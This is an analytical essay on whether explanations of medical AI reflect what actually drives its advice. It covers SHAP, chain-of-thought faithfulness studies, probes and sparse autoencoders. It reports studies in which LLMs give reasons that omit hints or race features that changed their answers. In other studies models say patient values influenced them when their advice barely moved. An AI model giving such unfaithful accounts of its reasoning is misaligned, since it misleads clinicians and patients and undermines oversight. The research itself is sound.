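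According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, SHAP explanations can also be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. This is a particular problem for patient values, because the patients whose preferences could change the advice are mostly those near the boundary. Patients far from it will usually get the same advice whatever they prefer.

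### Misreading the scores

Doctors can misread even a stable score. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a doctor using a model of heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, the SHAP score for age is −0.22, and most patients of about that age have similar scores. A 53-year-old's score is zero. The model still might not give the younger patient a higher risk if he were ten years older, because the two patients may differ in other ways that change the effect of age. The doctor could safely infer a higher risk from these scores only if the model were additive, like G. A doctor looking at a SHAP chart usually can't know whether her model is more like G or F.

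Doctors can misunderstand the model, as in that example, or mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the body. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* discusses a model that predicts when an inflamed gallbladder has begun to die. SHAP identified low potassium or sodium as an important predictor, and 87.7 per cent of patients with the condition had it, against 48.1 per cent of the others. The review warns against calling this a newly discovered risk factor. The levels may be lower because of the severity of the illness or its treatment, in which case correcting the potassium would not protect the gallbladder.

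The studies themselves now often include warnings like this. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, on fertility treatment, says that a high SHAP score for embryo quality is not evidence that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a live birth. But the warnings may not be enough. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in healthcare to explain to predict or to describe*, point out that many people who use explanations want causal ones, which these methods often cannot supply. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* (2025) argues that users find a causal reading hard to avoid. A doctor may then judge a model by whether its scores match her beliefs, and so trust a poor model or reject a good one.

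Leon's choice about dialysis requires causal information, since he needs to know what would happen to him with and without treatment. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (2025) argues that developers must build this information into a model from the start, by estimating risk under each treatment option. Applying SHAP to an ordinary risk model afterwards cannot add it.

### Finding faults

Feature attribution has a better record for finding errors. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, nearly always in those about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. Accuracy figures would not reveal a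 model's reliance on that number, but an explanation that listed it would make the problem obvious.

Reviews of clinical models describe similar uses. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* suggests that explanations may help catch leaked data and spurious correlations before a hospital starts using a model. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* applied SHAP to patients from other hospitals to check whether the model relied on the same inputs there. As with saliency maps, developers can then confirm a suspected fault by changing the input.

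An auditor could look for value judgements in the same way, by calculating scores for many patients. With the mild baseline, a preference for comfort care scores −0.3 in every severe case and 0 in every mild case for F, but −0.3 in every case for G. Plotting the scores of a few hundred patients would therefore distinguish F from G, which Leon's scores alone cannot do.

The auditor would need to know which version of SHAP the software used. Some versions replace omitted inputs with values typical of similar patients, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite work showing that these versions can give a large score to an input the model ignores. If older patients tend to prefer comfort care, a system that used only age could appear to take their wishes into account.

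### Models with no input for preference

Feature attribution can measure the weight given to a patient's preference only if the model has an input for that preference, and many clinical models have none. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of models for sepsis, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method, most often SHAP. The predictors these studies most commonly highlighted included age, lactate, organ function, vital signs and severity scores. The review's list does not include patients' wishes, even though doctors in intensive care often have to ask how much treatment a patient would accept.

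SHAP divides credit only among a model's inputs, so a patient's preference gets no score unless it is an input. This omission is easy to overlook when a chart seems complete. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* describes a chart with scores for age, diabetes, troponin (a sign of heart damage) and HDL cholesterol, and says it would allow "transparent shared decision-making". The chart might help a cardiologist explain a patient's risk, but it doesn't show what the patient wants, which is the patient's contribution to a shared decision.

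The kidney model in Frank and Leon's case has the same gap. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that only 16 of 169 studies reported any method of explanation, so most kidney models do not come with a chart.

Developers could add Leon's preference as an input, but in a model that predicts death it would not do what he hopes. Patients who ask for comfort care often die sooner, partly because they are sicker and partly because they decline treatment. The model would learn this, and Leon's preference might get a score of +0.15. That score would mean that people who share his wish have a higher risk of dying, and it would be the same whether the hospital later respected or ignored his wish.

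## Do a language model's stated reasons match what changed its recommendation?

A doctor can describe a patient's preference to a large language model in a sentence, with no special input, and the model can give its reasons in sentences too. Suppose Leon's doctor pastes his record into an LLM, adds that Leon wants to spend his remaining time at home, and asks about dialysis. The model recommends conservative management "because the patient values being at home". This stated reason may not answer Leon's question. The model might have recommended the same for Frank because of his age and heart disease, and it might have mentioned home only because the doctor did.

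LLMs often write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning text, before or with their answer. This tends to improve answers to difficult questions, and many researchers also treat the text as an explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to classify 1,000 papers on the technique from 2024 and 2025. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim held only if the chain of thought faithfully described how the model reached its output.

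### Three ways to edit a prompt

Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's parameters, but they can run the altered-input check by editing the prompt to add a hint, remove a fact that the explanation cites, or change an attribute such as the patient's sex or wishes. Because an LLM writes a new explanation each time, they can also see whether the explanation changes with the answer. If a hint changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation has left out a cause. If Leon's doctor mentions his wish to be at home, and the model then writes about that wish but gives the same advice, the new text probably doesn't explain the advice.

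Miles Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team rearranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on later questions where it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and their explanations justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

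Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added a hint containing an answer to the prompts of models trained to reason at length before answering. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about 25 per cent of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent.

### Hints in medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied these tests to medicine. They gave three commercial models 100 questions from MedQA, a collection written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning with the answer. When the hint was right, the models scored 99 or 100 per cent. The table shows the results when it was wrong.

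| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Of the models tested, Claude mentioned the hint most often in its explanations, but it chose the wrong answer about 80 per cent of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint.

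The researchers looked for mentions of the hint by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler ones. The prompt also presented the hint as a fact, and Afolabi and colleagues concede that compliance may be unsurprising in models trained to follow instructions. Leaving the hint out of the explanation is harder to excuse, because a doctor might well write "the consultant favours dialysis" in a prompt, and the LLM might then recommend dialysis and give four sentences on kidney function without mentioning the consultant.

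Patients may not be able to tell good answers from bad ones. In another part of the study, ten lay people and five doctors rated the models' replies to questions from an online medical forum. The doctors gave ChatGPT 4.03 out of 5 for accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49, while the lay people found all three about equally trustworthy.

The study also included a version of Turpin's test, with three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B. The models wrongly chose B on only 1 or 2 per cent of questions. The weakness that Turpin found in 2023 had almost disappeared, at least for these models and questions. Susceptibility to hints may fade in the same way, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since this study.

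### Removing the facts a model cites

In their main experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each quoting a phrase from the question. They then replaced one quoted phrase at a time with "REDACTED" and asked again. The answer changed for 10 per cent of the steps with ChatGPT, 11 per cent with Gemini and 12 per cent with Claude. The researchers took this as likely evidence, though not proof, that the explanations were unfaithful.

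However, after this procedure removes a phrase from the question, the model may still find the same information elsewhere in it. The researchers' sample question asks for the diagnosis of a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. They redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections. If the model gave the same answer as before, the test would count that step as having no effect, even though the redaction had removed almost no information.

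The test can also fail when nothing is repeated. Suppose an LLM recommends conservative management whenever at least two of three things are true: the patient is over 75, has serious heart disease, or wants to be at home. All three are true of Leon, and the model cites them all. Removing any one leaves two, so the advice stays the same and the test gives the explanation a score of zero, even though the advice depends on exactly those three reasons. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out more generally that removing single steps cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. Removing steps in combination would help, although an explanation with five steps has 31 possible combinations to test.

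Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps helped the models more often than it harmed them, but this is weak evidence that the reasoning was useless, because it compares rates from groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT initially got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Removing a step corrected a wrong answer 31 per cent of the time and spoiled a right one 5 per cent of the time. Since 5 per cent of 92 is more than 31 per cent of 8, its overall accuracy fell slightly. The high rate of corrections may only mean that a model changes its answer more easily when it was already unsure.

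Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test in September on six other models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer in 23.3 per cent of cases. The figure was 21.2 per cent when the original answer was right and 39.8 per cent when it was wrong. Answers also changed less often on questions that a model answered consistently over ten runs.

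Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify those answers with plausible medical language. Redundant clues explain the pattern at least as well. An easy question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model answers correctly and consistently, and would still do so if any one clue were removed.

More worryingly for Leon, the study also found that two runs of a model on the same question shared on average only about 3 to 14 per cent of their cited concepts, depending on the model, although the answer usually stayed the same. Some of the difference may be in wording, but if Leon's doctor asked twice, she could easily get the same advice for different reasons.

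### Changes that mean nothing

These tests also need to account for noise, since an LLM can change its answer after an edit that preserves the meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 MedQA cases. The model changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1 per cent when they only paraphrased one sentence. These rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first alone doesn't show that the model was sensitive to gender.

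Yang and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier medical study that had found LLMs sensitive to changes in patients' gender and writing style. When they compared these changes with paraphrases that altered a similar share of the text, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. With the same method, they found clear gender bias when models predicted people's occupations from short biographies, so the method can detect a real effect.

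Bolla and colleagues also paraphrased their questions and reported the results as a separate measure of stability. Comparing the two sets of figures gives a rough idea of how much of the 23.3 per cent might be noise.

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
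| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For the last three models, removing a supposedly important concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. The comparison is imperfect because the paraphrases rewrote the whole question and may have accidentally altered some details. Still, because noise could inflate the measured share of genuine reasons and redundancy could reduce it, I would not read either 10 per cent or 23 per cent as the proportion of a medical LLM's reasons that are real.

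There is little newer evidence. In their review, revised on 1 October 2026, Jiang and colleagues identified only one clinical study that removed reasoning steps in this way, by Afolabi's team. They did not include the September study, which in any case used GPT-4o-mini and other models that were not the latest commercial ones.

### Changing what the patient wants

Basu (2026) ran the test closest to Leon's question in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, changing what the patient wanted while keeping the medical facts the same. He used two cases drawn from notes on patients insured by Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

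To each case, Basu added one of 13 endings. One said that the patient had stated no preference. The other 12 were statements from opposite ends of six scales:

- quality of life against length of life
- willingness to take risks
- concern about cost
- natural against conventional treatment
- tolerance of a complicated treatment plan
- how much the patient wanted to decide for themselves

Four models each received every version once, making 2 × 13 × 4 = 104 trials, of which 100 produced usable output. In each trial, the model had to write a recommendation and rate its aggressiveness from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). It also had to mark as true or false whether it had acknowledged the patient's values and whether those values had influenced the recommendation.

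Basu measured the effect of each preference with a sensitivity index:

index = | score with the preference − score without it | / 4

The 4 is the largest possible change on a five-point scale. If a model rated its advice 3 with no stated preference and 2 when given Leon's preference, the index would be 0.25.

The models marked the patient's values as acknowledged in every usable trial with a stated preference. Three models also marked them as influential every time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 95 per cent of the time. But the average index was only 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.16 for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, which means the scores moved by 13 to 27 per cent of the scale, or about 0.5 to 1.1 points. Basu concludes that a model may report that it considered the patient's values even though its recommendation did not materially change.

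He also gives the shift as "3% to 7%" of the maximum, which conflicts with his index. Dividing 0.5 and 1.1 points by 4 gives roughly 13 and 27 per cent. Dividing by 4 again gives roughly 3 and 7 per cent, so the lower figures are probably a mistake.

For eight of the statements, Basu had predicted whether the advice should become more or less aggressive. DeepSeek-R1's advice moved in the predicted direction for all eight, Claude's and GPT-5.2's for six each, and Gemini's for five. Two of the statements are close to the views of Leon ("Quality of life matters more than length of life") and Frank (who would want to maximise longevity despite the side effects). The next table converts the index values for these two statements back into points.

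| Model | Score with no stated preference | Average change for Leon's view | Average change for Frank's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 (one case only) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Claude and Gemini seem to respond to Frank but not to Leon, partly because of where they started. A model that starts at 2 can rise by three points but fall by only one. DeepSeek-R1 started at 3 and fell by two points, the most it could, so its higher index may partly reflect its starting point in the middle of the scale. The averages also include four statements, about complicated plans and who decides, for which Basu expected no particular change in aggressiveness.

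A small shift is not always a fault. If a model's default advice is already conservative, that advice may not need to change for a patient who wants conservative care. Someone with chest discomfort may need the same first tests whatever she thinks about quality of life. A researcher would need to know how far a model should have shifted to say that it shifted too little, and Basu had no such standard.

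The study has other limits, most of which Basu acknowledges. It used two cases and ran each version once, without paraphrases, so it can't show how much the scores vary by chance. The models produced the aggressiveness scores themselves, and no clinician checked them against the recommendations. The acknowledgement is also a self-report, and the prompt had just told the model to integrate the patient's preferences into its reasoning. The study therefore compares two of a model's reports about its own advice. An LLM could rewrite its advice to suit Leon and leave the score at 2, or change the score without changing the advice. Basu treats the results as exploratory and plans a larger study with clinicians as judges.

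Most of these problems don't affect one finding. The models marked the patient's values as acknowledged both when the score moved by two points and when it did not move at all, so Leon can't tell from the acknowledgment which happened.

Basu also tried six changes to the prompt, using GPT-5.2 and the heart case. One required the model to list the patient's values and explain how each had affected the decision, much as a hospital might to make an LLM more transparent. The index fell slightly, from 0.167 to 0.146. Another had the model score every treatment option against several criteria. The index rose to 0.229, and five of eight shifts were in the predicted direction, up from four. None of the differences was statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that asking for more explanation made the advice more responsive.

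### Can reasoning be faithful if it leaves out the hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to judging a chain of thought by whether it mentions a hint. An LLM performs many calculations at once, and any short text must omit most of them. An explanation that leaves out the hint may therefore be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

Researchers tested three fairly small models on general questions, with hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80 per cent of the explanations did not mention it. The researchers then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed, and in one, 60 per cent did. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers, even though it left out the hint.

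Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question. With the professor's hint, one model had an almost 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50 per cent. The researchers see this as a sign that the models left the hint out for brevity. When the hint was in the formatting or in a hidden label, extra attempts made little difference.

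The 90 per cent figure is less reassuring for someone who reads only one explanation. If every attempt had the same 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be about 89 per cent (1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89). Leon's doctor would probably read one explanation and see nothing about the hint.

Barez and colleagues accept that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous. They think a chain of thought should name all the causally important factors and correctly describe how those factors led to the answer, though it need not report every internal calculation. They also acknowledge that a model may need its written steps to solve hard problems, so faithfulness could vary by task. They advise continuing to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but testing them separately before treating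 them as explanations.

Part of this dispute is about how much an explanation may leave out, and that depends on who is asking. Suppose the hospital's software contains a hidden standing instruction to favour dialysis, and the LLM writes four accurate sentences about survival before recommending it. Replacing those sentences with dots might well change the recommendation, in which case they would pass Zaman and Srivastava's test. A developer could learn something from them. But the sentences are about survival rather than time at home because of the instruction, and Leon wants to know what was weighed against his wish. The stricter standard suits his purposes better, although a missing hint does not prove that the rest of the reasoning had no effect on the recommendation.

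*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that LLMs' explanations of themselves help to predict what they will do. It uses a form of the new-case check, in which five other models read an explanation and predict the first model's answer to an altered input. It also counts how many explanations are highly misleading, meaning that all five predictions are wrong. A hospital could apply the same check to patient values. If an LLM tells Leon that his wish to be at home decided its recommendation, a reader should expect it to recommend dialysis for Frank, whose medical facts are the same. The doctor can test this by running Frank's record through the LLM.

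## Can a model's internal activations show which values it uses?

An LLM's written reasons may leave out what changed its advice, so researchers can look at its calculations instead. As a model processes Leon's record, each layer updates the vectors that represent the words. The numbers in those vectors are the model's activations. Leon's wish to be at home can affect the advice only by changing some of these numbers, so they must contain the answer to his question. But the numbers are unlabeled, and researchers need tools to work out what they represent.

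### Probes

A probe is a small, separate model that tries to read one fact from the activations. To build one for Leon's wish, a researcher would collect several hundred records and label each patient as preferring time at home or a longer life. She would run the records through the LLM, save the activations from one layer, and fit a formula that predicts the label:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

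Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights (one per activation) and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If the formula also works on records she held back, that layer contains the information in an easily extracted form.

Probes often do well on medical material. In *MedProb* (2026), they averaged about 81 per cent accuracy on three sets of questions about medical images. A more flexible type of probe was not consistently better.

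However, a probe can find information that the model never uses. Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is 1 for patients who would rather be at home and 0 for everyone else, and the second is the expected gain from dialysis. If the next layer calculates the recommendation from the second alone, a probe will identify Leon's wish every time, even though it doesn't affect the advice.

Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) used them to look for signs of a collapsed lung in the activations of models that read chest X-rays. Many of the patients with the condition already had a chest drain. On X-rays without a drain, the probe's area under the curve for the model Lingshu fell from 0.786 to 0.598, so the probe had partly been detecting the drain. On another collection of X-rays it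 reached 0.851, which suggests that the model also represented the condition itself. In the models that failed to report collapsed lungs, information about the condition was clearest in the early layers and faded towards the output.

### Hazards found inside a model but missing from its answers

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, compared what a probe could find with what a model did. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 messages from patients or descriptions of them, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A probe separated the hazardous cases from the others with an area under the curve of 0.982. The model flagged only 65 of the 144 hazardous cases (45 per cent) in its replies.

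The researchers call this a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, but that figure is too high. They subtracted a detection rate from an area under the curve, which measures something else. The program that scored the replies also missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", and a better version raised the detection rate to 73 per cent. Doctors had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages, so a probe that could only tell invented cases from real ones would have had an area under the curve of about 0.83. The model probably failed to act on some of the hazards it had detected, but perhaps much less often than the 53-point figure implies.

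Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by steering, which means changing the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs. They took the average activations for the hazards the model had caught, subtracted the average for those it had missed, and added a multiple of the result to each new case:

new *h* = *h* + *α* × direction

With *α* = 1, this corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards and made 5 of the 65 correct answers wrong, and a random direction did about as well. With *α* = 10, it corrected 19 missed hazards and made 4 correct answers wrong. So even a probe that finds the relevant information almost perfectly may give researchers only a weak way to change the model's answer.

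### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels and splits the activations into a large number of features, in the hope that each will correspond to one recognisable idea. It has two parts. The encoder turns the activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which most entries are zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

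*z* = *f*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

rebuilt *h* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The function *f* sets low values to zero. Training adjusts the other terms so that the rebuilt activations match the originals while few features are active at once. *PSF-Med* (2026) applied an autoencoder with about 16,000 features to a version of MedGemma, and about 77 features were active for each word or part of a word.

Researchers must then work out what each feature means, usually by reading the passages that activate it most or asking an LLM to summarise them. To test a feature's effect, they can raise its value or set it to zero, rebuild the activations and continue running the model with them.

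The method depends on the quality of the autoencoder. Basu and colleagues trained their own on only 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at a time. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but increasing the activation of the top 20 changed no answers. They acknowledge that a better autoencoder might have had more effect.

### A feature linked to Black patients

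The most revealing medical study of this kind is *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025). It used ready-made autoencoders for two of Google's open models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Ahsan and Wallace ran hospital discharge notes from MIMIC-III through the models, recorded each feature's highest value in each note, and used these values to train a probe to predict whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3 per cent of the notes mentioned race.

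In both models, the feature that best predicted race responded to references to African Americans. On its own, it predicted race only moderately well, with an area under the curve of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It was active on "African-American" and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But it was also active on "cocaine" and on mentions of prison, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police.

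To test whether the feature could affect a decision, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models summaries of 500 hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The models had to state the patient's race, then answer yes or no and explain why. When Ahsan and Wallace raised the feature's activation, the proportion of "yes" answers rose by 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.80 in the larger. Raising the activation of a feature linked to white patients changed the proportion by −0.01 and 0.09, respectively.

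None of the models' explanations mentioned race. In one example, the smaller model changed its answer from no to yes and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition, none of which the researchers had changed. The reply began with "Race: African American" because the prompt required it, but a doctor could not have told from the reasons that race had affected the answer.

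The size of the effect is weak evidence of how the models treat Black patients in ordinary use. The researchers chose how far to raise the feature by looking for many "yes" answers without garbled text, which favours a large effect. The feature also responds to words about violence, so raising it may have introduced the idea of violence directly, as well as race. The contrast with the feature for white patients is still striking, and either explanation would be a serious fault in a hospital's software.

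### Adding a feature and removing it

Raising a feature's activation shows that the feature can change the output, but not that the model was already using it. Similarly, a drug can raise a healthy person's blood pressure without being the cause of anyone else's high blood pressure. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers need to remove it, which Ahsan and Wallace also did.

In a simple task, the models had to invent a patient with a given condition, and they made far too many of these patients Black. Setting the feature to zero reduced that proportion more than telling the models to avoid stereotypes did.

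| Condition | Model | Black patients before | With the instruction | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The more realistic tasks used hospital notes or descriptions of patients in pain, with only the stated race changed. The models had to say whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should receive pain medication. In all five tests, race made a statistically significant difference to how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no". This time, the researchers removed every feature they could link to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This did not reduce the difference in three tests and reduced it only slightly in the other two, by 0.05 from 0.51 and by 0.03 from 0.18 on a log-odds scale. Telling the model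 not to make assumptions based on race worked better in four of the five tests, although the model overcorrected in the test on cocaine abuse.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in a realistic note, race may be spread across many features and mixed up with clinical ideas. Leon's wish could present the same problem, since such wishes tend to be more common in older, frailer patients. Removing a feature that represents them might have little effect, or might remove medical information the model needs.

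### Internal and stated reasons in medicine

In their review, Jiang and colleagues identified no clinical work that measured the difference between a model's internal and stated reasoning, and they placed all such research outside medicine. Ahsan and Wallace's study from a year earlier is a counterexample. They changed something inside the model, saw the answer change, and checked whether the explanation mentioned it.

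The review also found no clinical studies that tested the causal role of internal representations, but Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) had come close to such a test in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. When they asked OLMo-7B, an open model, to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94 per cent were women. They then copied in activations from the sentence "The patient is Male", at one word in one layer. When they at least doubled those activations, every invented patient was a man. Patching also affected the model's predictions of which patients were at risk of depression.

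Jiang and colleagues say that a single reviewer screened the sources and that they did not keep a complete search log, so an omission is not surprising. They are right that there is little evidence. Ahsan and Wallace introduced the cause into the model themselves and used a keyword search to look for it in the explanations. A fuller comparison would use ordinary records, identify which features changed the advice, and check whether the model's reasons matched them.

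### Diagnoses and medical images

Most of the other recent medical work is about diagnoses. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used the billing codes on 8,617 discharge notes as labels for 17 broad disease categories. They found features for these categories in all eleven open models they tested. In the Qwen models, the best single feature distinguished a category with an area under the curve of 0.80 to 0.92. The researchers stress that a model may not use the information a probe finds, so they also steered the models. Steering the Qwen models towards the relevant category produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. The gain is small, but it is some evidence that the models use these directions.

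*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) found that ten features could recover up to 87.8 per cent of an imaging model's performance on later tasks. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) steered features to reduce particular kinds of error in written scan reports. Results for health records are weaker. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) trained autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, and only 21 per cent of the features recurred. Changing individual features had no statistically significant effect on the model's output.

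Diagnoses are convenient to study because hospitals already record them. No billing code records whether a patient would accept a shorter life for more time at home, so researchers studying values have to produce the labels another way.

### Values from training and values from a prompt

One way to look for a value in a model's activations is to compare replies that express it with replies that don't, as judged by another LLM. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* for ten values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, including security, benevolence and tradition. They collected replies to thousands of real users' questions under two conditions. In the first, the model had no instruction about values, so any value it expressed came from training. In the second, a prompt told it to prioritise a particular value. For each condition, they subtracted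 the average activations of replies that did not express the value from those of replies that did. This gave them two directions for each value, which they called intrinsic (from the first condition) and prompted (from the second).

The two directions overlapped only partly. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B with each one and gave it a values questionnaire in five languages, with answers on a six-point scale. The intrinsic directions raised the score for the target value by an average of 1.74 points, and the prompted ones raised it by 2.21. With the overlap removed, the intrinsic directions added only 0.47, while the prompted ones still added 1.62. The part found only in prompted replies also made the models better at following some instructions unrelated to values, such as which gender to use in a translation. Some of what looks like a value inside a model may therefore be a general tendency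 to follow the prompt.

If a hospital's LLM has learned to favour survival and Leon's doctor types in his wish, the learned preference and Leon's wish may affect the reply partly through different activations. A tool built from the model's default replies could therefore miss the effect of the wish. This is an extrapolation, because these prompts told the model to hold a value itself, while Leon's doctor would be telling it what a patient values.

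### Reading the priority between two values

Leon cares about how the model weighs his wish against another value. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tried to read such priorities directly from a model's activations. They wrote 379 requests that set two of ten values against each other. In one, a user has decided to cash out a pension early to buy a food truck and asks for help, which sets wellbeing against autonomy. In many runs, they told the model which value to put first. Another LLM scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value, and they used the difference between the two scores to measure the reply's priority.

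For each pair of values, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicted this difference from the activations. They then looked for a single axis that the formulas for different pairs had in common, and gave each value a number on it, called a loading. The predicted priority of one value over another is:

margin = (loading of the first − loading of the second) × *z*

*z* is the position of the current activations on the shared axis. Suppose wellbeing has a loading of 0.3 and autonomy −0.2, a difference of 0.5. If *z* is 2, the margin is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the method predicts a reply that favours wellbeing. If *z* is −2, the margin is −1, and it predicts a reply that favours autonomy. The loadings are the same for every request, but *z* changes with the request and the reply.

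With this method, Che and Wu could predict the outcome for a pair of values without using any scored replies for that pair. Across five models, the average area under the curve was between 0.69 and 0.81. These predictions used activations from the whole reply, so a user could already read the reply instead. In a separate test on three pairs, the method learned from scored examples of each pair and made its prediction before the model wrote anything. Its area under the curve was 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a program that saw only the words of the request and instruction.

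Steering also worked, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. Pushing the activations one way and then the other moved the priority score by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Pushing them along random directions moved it by an average of 3.2 points, although a few of those directions had large effects.

The method is far from measuring how a medical system weighs a patient's values. It wasn't tested on clinical decisions, and the paper's examples concern topics such as wasp nests and café reviews. A single LLM judged all the replies. Because there is only one axis, changing the sign of *z* reverses the order of all ten values, and most people's priorities don't change that way. The axis mainly separated helpfulness and autonomy from protective values such as privacy and wellbeing, and was worse at separating the protective values from each other. Che and Wu also say they have not identified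 the mechanism the model uses to settle conflicts between values.

The margin also doesn't measure how much of one value the model would trade for another. A margin of 1 predicts that the model will favor wellbeing, but not how many days at home it would trade for a longer life. The researchers note that the margins need further calibration before anyone can compare their sizes across pairs.

### Access, labels and the missing answer key

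To use any of these tools, a hospital would need access to the model's activations. The LLM studies described above used open models, mostly with 2 to 32 billion parameters, which anyone can download and inspect. Customers cannot inspect the leading commercial models this way, so a hospital would have to ask the developer to run a probe and then trust the result. Findings from a small open model may not apply to a commercial one.

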